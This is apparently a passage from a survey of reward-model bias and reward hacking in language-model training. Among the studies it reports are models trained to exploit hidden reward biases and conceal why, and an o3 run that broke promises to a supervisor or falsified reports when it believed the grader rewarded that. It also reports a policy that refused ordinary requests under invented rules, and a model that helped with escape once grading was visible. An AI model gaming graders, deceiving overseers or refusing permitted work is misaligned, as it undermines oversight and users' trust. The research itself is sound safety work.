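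The researchers first trained the model on documents written by a language model, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, which described these biases as real discoveries from a study at Oxford. This taught the model about the biases without rewarding it for exploiting them. The researchers then set five biases aside and trained the model to exploit the other 47, first on about 70,000 example conversations that exploited them wherever possible, then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the same 47 biases. They removed every example conversation in which any of the five held-out biases could have applied, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized those five.

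To measure the result, they gave the model ordinary chat prompts and had another language model check each answer. For each bias, they computed

exploitation rate = answers that exploit the bias / answers in which it could apply.

For the chocolate bias, the exploitation rate is the share of recipe answers that include chocolate in the recipe. The documents alone barely changed the exploitation rates. During the later training, the rates rose substantially for the 47 rewarded biases, as expected, but they also rose for the five that the researchers had never rewarded. One of these was a preference for poems that end by discussing the poem itself.

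The researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of five biases and got similar results. When they left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model exploited the biases much less. This is good evidence that the model was using what it had learned from the documents, which would have mattered little if training on 47 odd habits had only made its behavior stranger in general.

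A second test used biases that were in neither the documents nor the training. The researchers put several news articles in a prompt, including one about a newly discovered bias, and asked a question about a different article. In one example, the new bias was toward blocks of computer code, and the question was about solar panels. The model answered the question but needlessly formatted part of its answer as code.

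To check whether the model was just following any suggestion it read, the researchers replaced the article with ones about the preferences of four other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. They subtracted the average exploitation rate for those groups from the rate for reward models. The difference was close to zero before the later training and rose during it, so the model had become more responsive to the preferences of reward models in particular.

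Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got a similar result with a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, training the model to prefer answers that exploited many of the biases over answers that exploited few. They then tested ten biases, five rewarded and five not, with 100 prompts each, and exploitation increased for both groups. Fine-tuning only on the high-scoring answers generalized worse, possibly because the training then included no low-scoring answers for contrast.

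They also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several biases, such as adding movie recommendations, encouraging users to vote and writing numbers with needless decimal places. The same feature was active when the model read the documents about biases, which suggests that the behaviors have a common source within the model. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its activity doesn't reliably indicate exploitation.

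In both experiments, the researchers deliberately produced the behavior. Their documents described each bias explicitly, and the training rewarded dozens of them at once. The results show that a model can learn to use information about reward models in this general way, but not that ordinary training makes this likely. Some of the same conditions do exist in ordinary training. Researchers publish work on reward model biases, so a model trained on web text may well learn that many reward models favor long or flattering answers.

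Such a model could also be hard to recognize. Marks and colleagues trained theirs to conceal why it behaved as it did, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the training data found the explanation, one of them after a single researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, spent more than 70 hours of researchers' time, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors and never found their cause. The researchers had made the task artificially hard by training the model to keep the secret, but they had also made it artificially easy by leaving documents in the data that revealed the answer.

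### Does ordinary training produce reward-seeking?

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the reward favors what developers want. Their behavior differs only when they have reason to believe that the reward conflicts with what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to test for reward-seeking, which it defines as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model or a set of software tests.

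Their method changes those beliefs by training on invented documents, much as Anthropic's experiment did. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers some trait f and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f).

If the model writes code with single quotation marks 70% of the time when it believes the grader likes them, and 30% of the time when it believes users do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A gap of zero means that beliefs about the grader and beliefs about users had equal influence, and a negative gap means that beliefs about users had more.

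The documents have to describe a conflict between the parties' preferences because, in early trials, models that were told about only one party's preferences tended to assume that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that started using single quotation marks to please its grader would then look the same as one trying to please users.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the version meant to please users slightly favored the grader. The original model already favored the grader, so the researchers think this version had not fully learned to please users.

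They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results on 14 sets of coding tasks, using three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model sided with the grader more at later stages, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the model's preference for one over the other changed little during training. If the model had simply become better at remembering the documents, these comparisons should have changed too, so the shift seems specific to the grader. The shift was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

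The largest effect was on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or leave its task unfinished.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

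In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. At the late stage, the model therefore usually broke its promise when it believed that the leadership wanted honesty and the grader didn't. In one published example, the model recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader would only run software tests, and concluded that it should make the promise and break it. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

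The late model broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded finishing as it did before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two conditions. An evaluator who saw only the more honest behavior could easily conclude that the model was trustworthy.

These results come from a single training run, and the researchers tested versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. The documents described automatic code graders, not reward models trained on people's choices. The experiment is therefore evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. It doesn't show that training on human preferences has the same effect, or that the model had learned any real reward model's biases.

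The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a small course project, vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The effect did not appear. The project's code and results are public, so it is easier to examine than the study of o3.

One possible explanation is that the two models trained on different ranges of tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Its reasoning is that a habit earns reward only on tasks that favor it, while working out what the grader rewards can succeed on all of them.

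Suppose that on each kind of task, 10% of a model's answers use a habit that the grader rewards, and one answer in 10,000 comes from working out what the grader rewards. Suppose also that both approaches get the same reward, and that a full training run makes a rewarded approach about 22,000 times (exp(10)) as common relative to answers that use neither. If all the tasks are of one kind, both approaches grow by this factor, and the habit ends up in 99.9% of answers. If there are ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, then each habit gets a tenth of the training and grows only 2.7-fold. Working out what the grader rewards is reinforced on every kind of task, so it still grows 22,000-fold and ends up in about 65% of answers.

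This example assumes that habits stay with the tasks that reward them, but the goblins show that habits can spread to other tasks. It also assumes that the model is equally good on every task at guessing what the grader will reward. If habits spread easily or the guesses are often wrong, reward-seeking has less of an advantage.

Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research, is an attempt to make such arguments quantitative. It could help distinguish traits that spread because the reward favors them from traits that spread because the model is trying to earn reward. The two cases call for different responses, because removing a biased reward removes the incentive for a particular habit, but a reward-seeking model would look for whatever the new reward favors.

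A model can also exploit its rewards without seeking reward in general. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests, which it may do out of habit, without reasoning about how the grader will respond. To see how often exploiting rewards and seeking them go together, they tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The average grader gap on one point of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5. Redwood judged that the Kimi model had also learned to cheat less thoroughly.

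Models that learn to seek reward on graded tasks may not do so elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks. When nothing suggested grading, it was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to help with the plot and to escape when they added a prompt about grading and made a grader clearly visible.

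## Do training methods without a human-preference reward model avoid the problem?

Developers can train a policy without a reward model fitted to people's choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it directly on preference pairs, and other methods take their scores from a language model, a written rubric or a program that checks the work. Each method removes some sources of bias, but all of them still train the policy to favor some answers over others, so it can learn any consistent mistake about which answers to favor.

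### Direct preference optimization

DPO turns the formula for the best policy around, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues did to compare chat models:

reward = β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + β · log Z.

The first term, called the implicit reward, measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference policy does. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so log Z cancels:

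P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B) / π_ref(B))).

DPO puts this probability into the usual loss and adjusts the policy's own parameters to fit the raters' choices.

Suppose raters choose the padded egg answer over the short one 73% of the time. A reward model would learn to score the padded answer one point higher. DPO fits the same choices by multiplying the odds of the padded answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, this raises the padded answer's share from 80% to 97%, which is also its share under the best policy for that reward model. Both methods therefore produce the same bias if they fit the data perfectly.

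Basic DPO has the practical advantage of learning from a fixed set of pairs, so the policy can't keep producing new answers that exploit an error in the scores. Consistent with this, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that their policies picked up less extra formatting from one fixed batch than from training on fresh answers. But *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar kinds of answers. Developers also have no reward model to test before training, although they can compute the implicit reward on counterfactual pairs afterwards.

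DPO can lengthen answers through both the preference labels and the loss. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so if the preferred answers are usually longer, the policy learns to write more, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. Length also affects how strongly a pair influences training, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared 1,000 random pairs and found larger losses when the preferred answer was the longer one, which gives those pairs more weight. A variant called SimPO divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which addresses the length effect in the loss but does not change the labels.

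*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares a model trained by DPO on GPT-4o's preferences with one trained on a simple rule that counted the larger model's answer as the better one. The first wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average, probably because GPT-4o prefers long answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that DPO exploits length more as the training budget grows, and concludes that the problem is not just a bug in reward models.

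### Language models as judges

A language model that judges answers costs less than human raters, doesn't get tired and applies the same written instructions every time. A policy can also learn the judge's preferences very quickly. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) trained a small Qwen model by DPO on 89 judge-labeled pairs in under five minutes. The judge had most often criticized repetition, and measured repetition fell from 0.114 to zero. A score for how much the text resembled speech rose from 2.06 to 3.67. Objecting to repetition was reasonable, so the change was an improvement, but a model could presumably learn an unreasonable preference just as fast.

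In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to see which ones a policy would exploit. One language model scored answers for quality, and another added 0.5 points if an answer had a chosen trait: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The bonus was large, since they counted any quality score above 0.5 as a success. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on instruction-following and health tasks, with one trait per run.

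The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. On the instruction-following tasks, this began after 116 steps for the favored words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. The more often a trait went with success early in training, the sooner the policy exploited it. The favored words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, while self-praise was more common in failures. The favored words probably spread at first because they appeared in answers that were rewarded for succeeding, which gave the policy more examples to reinforce. In the other two runs, the policy may have produced the favored trait too rarely to learn from it.

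Training without a planted bias raised the policy's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a language model, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher than the one trained without a bonus (10.5 against 8.5). Checking a policy with a second judge may therefore miss a bias that both judges share.

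Policies also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against them. When the judges scored without reasoning first, every policy ended up scoring high with its judge and low with gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but policies still hacked that judge.

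Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed much better, because gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to the policies trained with them. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it refused ordinary requests, invented rules that forbade them and praised its own refusals. GPT-4.1 also gave this policy high scores, rating it at 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, ahead of several far more capable models. Few human raters would have rewarded such answers, so replacing people with a judge can introduce biases that people don't have, such as the preference for sycophantic answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured in judges.

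Judges may also favor their own writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies this self-preference on open-ended tasks and considers writing style and training data as possible causes. If a judge preferred text it found predictable, training a policy against it could make the policy write more and more like the judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested for such a preference in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after fine-tuning and DPO. Training made the models' own stories more predictable. But when the models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, and the data make an increase of more than about five points unlikely.

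Training made these judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories. A judge may have learned to favor length from preference data, so it is not fully independent of human raters. The experiment compared judges on pairs of stories, so it doesn't show how a policy's style would change after training against them.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a prompt, such as "mentions that the drug can cause drowsiness". A judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria as a share of the total. Developers can read and edit a rubric, which they can't do with a reward model's preferences, and specific criteria reduce the influence of the judge's own preferences.

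There is some evidence that training on written criteria works. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blind test of a policy trained on written specifications for each prompt. A majority of the human annotators preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original policy's in 8.7%; the rest were undecided. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a judge with a checklist that was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

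In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to apply the rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated the share where three stronger models all rejected that credit. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

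The judges' mistakes were similar in both cases. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that an answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A policy can exploit all three by touching on many topics without being precise about any of them.

Better judging did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were unbalanced. On the medical questions, even after training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

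Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, bloated or off topic. The policy's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. These patterns are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. The models that preferred the original policy may also be biased, but such judges tend to like long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is fairly convincing.

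### Tests and proofs

Flattery has no effect on a program that compares a math answer with an answer key. Such checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the math answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. Random errors also do limited harm. In one study they cite, a model reached 72.0% on a math test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, programming tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward but didn't reduce accuracy on new problems.

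Errors that depend on a trait of the answer can be much worse. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long sums with decimals. The model got about 20% right at the start of training. The checker made different mistakes in different runs.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
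| A random half | 82.2% |
| Any that contain "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Any that contain "python" | 0.6% |

When the checker rewarded "Certainly!", the policy learned to open with that word and then work through the sum as usual. Accuracy stopped improving once nearly every answer earned the reward, because the policy had little left to learn from. When the checker rewarded "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the output, which ruined its arithmetic. The same checker error didn't harm a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote "python" during training. The original policy also didn't learn to exploit the error when the checker accepted "python" only half the time.

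It also matters whether a checker makes the same mistake on many prompts. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Both earn the same reward, so the formula for the best policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and predicts that wrong answers will keep their starting share of accepted answers, about 13%.

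In training, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, but individual runs ended between 2% and 56%. Because the problems share parameters, training on a problem that rejects a wrong answer also makes the model less likely to give that answer on other problems. When every problem accepts the same wrong answer, none of them has this effect, so a consistent error, or bias, is more likely to survive training than one that varies between problems.

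Checkers outside such experiments have similar gaps. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with automatic checks, including GPT-5, often just listed each train's direction, because the checker tested only whether the directions were right. GPT-4o and other models without such training did not do this.

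Shapira and colleagues call bias in this kind of reward a "specification failure". The checker should accept correct work, so if it favors wrong work, someone has written the check badly and can in principle fix it. A reward model trained on people's choices, however, may reproduce those choices accurately and still be biased. Correcting it requires deciding which of the raters' preferences to override. The distinction helps in choosing a repair, but the policy learns from whatever earns the reward in both cases.

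*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how some developers add a preference reward model or a language model judge to stop policies from exploiting checks on whether they followed instructions. This can bring back the biases that the checks were meant to avoid.

### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

Developers also use reward models to choose which answers to keep as fine-tuning examples. The policy never receives a reward, but it still learns the reward model's preferences by imitating the selected answers. A policy that perfectly imitated the winners in the earlier best-of-16 example would praise the question in about 19% of its answers, up from 5%. If the rewards were otherwise distributed as before, a second round would raise the share to about 54%.

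*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) isolates this effect by varying the weight a reward model gives to particular criteria, using each version to select answers from the same pool, and fine-tuning a separate policy on each selection. The prompts and training settings stay the same, so differences between the policies should come from which answers were selected.

A practical advantage of selecting training examples over training against a score is that developers can inspect the examples first. They could detect a preference for a trait by comparing how often it appears before and after filtering, but only if someone thinks to count it. OpenAI found mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data only after training had begun.

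| Method | Source of the preference | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Whoever labeled the pairs | Length |
| Language model judge | The judge's training and instructions | Length, sycophancy, self-praise |
| Written rubric | The authors of the criteria and the judge that applies them | Covering many points at the expense of accuracy and brevity |
| Tests and answer checkers | The definition of a pass | Shortcuts that pass without solving the task |
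| Selection by a reward model | The reward model that picks the examples | The same as the reward model's |

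## Can a bias be removed without creating another?

Several repairs reduce the bias they target, at least in tests on fixed sets of answers. There is much less evidence about what happens when a policy trains on the repaired reward. In one experiment that included this training, a length penalty shortened answers but also made the policy less accurate and more confident.

### Adding pairs in which the biased answer loses

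If a reward model learned a bias from its training data, new data may correct it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on the four reward models whose biases they had measured, using a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, such as jargon. They then had GPT-4o add the trait to the losing answer, and paired this rewritten loser with the original winner. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from LMArena, so that the new data would not be too different from normal conversations, and fine-tuned the reward models on the mixture.

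Averaged over the five traits, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The results varied widely between traits.

| Trait | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The method made reward models worse on two traits, structure (such as lists) and sycophancy, because every new pair trains the reward model to score the response with the trait lower. Neither trait needed that correction, since people preferred structure about as often as the reward models did, and the reward models' skew toward sycophancy was already slightly smaller than people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe both results as overcorrection. A developer could avoid it by first comparing the reward model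 with people, then adding pairs only for traits that the reward model overvalues. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together improved all three.

The new pairs also don't isolate the trait they are meant to teach, because the winner and the rewritten loser were already different answers. The reward model can therefore fit a pair partly by recognizing which answer was better before the rewrite. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training itself rather than from targeting the trait. When He and colleagues tried a similar repair, an equal amount of ordinary preference data gave most of the same gain on one of their two tests.

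RewardBench scores barely changed, which suggests the repair did little general damage. But Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is only a coarse measure of how useful a reward model will be afterwards.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues repaired finished reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. To find the part of h that corresponds to hedging, the researchers averaged h over many answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and subtracted the average over the same answers without that opening. Scaling the difference to length one gives a direction p. They then replaced h with

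h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p.

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends along the direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. To correct several biases at once, the researchers made the directions perpendicular to one another and removed each in turn.

Many reward models compute the reward as a weighted sum of the entries of h, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each unit along the hedging direction lowers the reward by one point, and a hedged answer extends 2 units along it while a plain answer extends 0.5. The hedged answer then loses 1.5 points more than the plain one. Setting α = 1 removes this difference and α = 0.5 halves it, without changing the rest of either answer's reward.

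The repair almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging a right answer and brought the reward models closer to the ranking that Fein and colleagues consider ideal. On questions a reward model got right, it still scored plain answers above hedged ones, but on questions it got wrong, it now scored hedged answers higher.

The researchers built the length direction from short and long solutions to school math problems. Removing it narrowed the gap between the reward models' accuracy on short and long correct solutions, whether a model had rewarded length or penalized it. On the general answers in RewardBench 2, removing the same direction also cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, the old reward model that favored long answers. For Skywork's Llama model, which had penalized long math solutions, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Removing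 a direction for answer order helped three of the five models.

How much of a bias to remove depends on the reward model. In the test with confidence labels, full removal roughly doubled the correlation between the label the larger Skywork Qwen model favored and whether it got the question right, from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork's Llama model, full removal cut that correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while partial removal (α = 0.5) left it unchanged. The Llama model apparently had useful information about its own accuracy along the same direction as the bias.

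Removing the length direction slightly lowered general accuracy, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, and removing all the directions together lowered it by the same amount. Fein and colleagues showed statistically that the loss was under five points, but five points is a loose standard, since about that much separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This is understandable, because a reward model should favor agreement only when the user is right, and subtracting one fixed direction can't take that into account. The researchers expect the preference for familiar writing styles to be hard to remove this way too, since it probably has several sources that vary between prompts.

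### Penalizing agreement

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Let m₁ be the mean of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the mean over its correcting answers. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty divides them by exp(λ/β). The two effects cancel when

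λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀)).

The maximum sets the penalty to zero when training would make agreement rarer anyway.

In the earlier example, half of the answers agree with a mistaken user and 1% of the corrections are excellent. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1.19, so training would raise agreement from 50% to 70%. A penalty of 0.83 points keeps it at 50%. At β = 0.5 the required penalty is only 0.19, and at β = 0.2 no penalty is needed, because the excellent corrections are enough to stop training from raising agreement. A developer who changes β therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

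Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary best policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. The penalty shifts probability from agreeing answers to correcting ones but doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group, so the policy keeps whatever else it learned about writing good answers of each kind. However, the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so if the reference policy is already sycophantic, the trained policy will be equally sycophantic.

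A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a mistaken belief. This version keeps average agreement at its starting level, but agreement can still rise on individual prompts.

This analysis is theoretical. Shapira and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N less sycophantic. But nobody has measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. The minimal penalty also requires a program that recognizes both when a user is mistaken and when an answer agrees with them. People often imply their opinions instead of stating them, and an answer can support a view without saying so. Shapira and colleagues warn that any real detector will make errors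 and that the policy may learn to exploit them.

### Ensembles and robust training

Some repairs, such as ensembles, don't target a particular trait. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If five reward models make independent errors of similar size, averaging their scores cuts the typical error by more than half. Averaging doesn't reduce an error they all share, and reward models trained on similar data are likely to share many. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Fein and colleagues add that an ensemble can't remove one specific unwanted trait.

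Robust training methods change the data or the training procedure so that the reward model relies less on superficial cues. They are similarly weak against biases that actually predict which answer won, as the experiments on alignment tampering showed.

### A length penalty that hurt accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested how correcting the reward for length affects the trained policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using Skywork V2 Llama 8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps at β = 0.02.

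To check for side effects, the researchers asked the trained policies 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The policies had to give each answer with the probability that it was right, and a language model marked the answers. The researchers also tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and measured how often the policies abandoned a right answer when a user objected.

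| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers, as intended. But with the larger penalty, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. The four runs with the larger penalty varied a lot, but the top of the 95% interval for their accuracy (29% to 52%) is still just below the interval for the runs without a penalty (53% to 58%).

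A developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the repair a success. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that repairing one bias shifts optimization onto another unwanted trait without improving true quality. In their explanation, the reward models already prefer confident wording, so hedging lowers the reward even before the length penalty applies. The penalty then lowers it further because hedges add tokens. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so the larger length penalty subtracts another 0.7 points.

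This explanation is plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence raised the policy's stated confidence. It also explains the 4-percentage-point rise in confidence better than the 15-point fall in accuracy. They did not check whether the penalized policies refused more questions, which would also lower accuracy, though they consider this unlikely.

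Other experiments have found similar side effects. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three other language models, using PPO and a different reward model. Answer quality still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which the penalty didn't address. They showed this with examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of a policy trained without the penalty. In image recognition, Li and colleagues (2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

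Length may be linked to sycophancy as well. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and prompts. A penalty on length could therefore favor endorsement, even if the reward model did not prefer it. But when the models had to give a separate yes-or-no verdict on the poster, verdicts in the poster's favor were not reliably linked to reply length.

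### How the reference policy changes the outcome

A simplified example shows why the effect of a repair is hard to predict from the reward model alone. Suppose a reward model adds one point for length and one for confident wording, and a repair removes the point for length. Half of the reference policy's answers are long and half are confident. The formula for the best policy at β = 1 then gives these shares of confident answers:

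| In the reference policy | Confident answers before the repair | Confident answers after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of long answers hedge, 80% of short ones are confident | 61% | 73% |
| Length and confidence are unrelated | 73% | 73% |
| 80% of long answers are confident, 80% of short ones hedge | 83% | 73% |

In the first row, the length bonus favored answers that mostly hedge, which partly offset the confidence bonus, so removing the length bonus makes the policy more confident. In the last row, removing it makes the policy less confident. The reward model and the repair are identical in all three rows, so any test that scores them on a fixed set of answers will give the same result for all three.

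Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a repair by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward.

| True quality | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Some other unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

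The length experiment belongs in the bottom right cell if trivia accuracy is taken as a measure of true quality. The right-hand column includes changes in either direction, so a repair that also reduced another bias would count as having a side effect. This is stricter than many developers would want.

Their first theorem concerns tests on an audit distribution, meaning a fixed set of prompts and answers. They construct four reference policies for which the reward model, the repair, the audit distribution and the true quality of every answer are the same. The outcome after training is a success for the first policy, a success with a side effect for the second, a bias substitution for the third and an overcorrection for the fourth. Any test on the audit distribution therefore gives the same score in all four cases, even if it measures more traits or uses the true quality of each answer.

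This proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Benchmark scores do partly predict how well a policy will turn out. Lamparth and colleagues cite Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), who added different amounts of error to the training labels of ten reward models and optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

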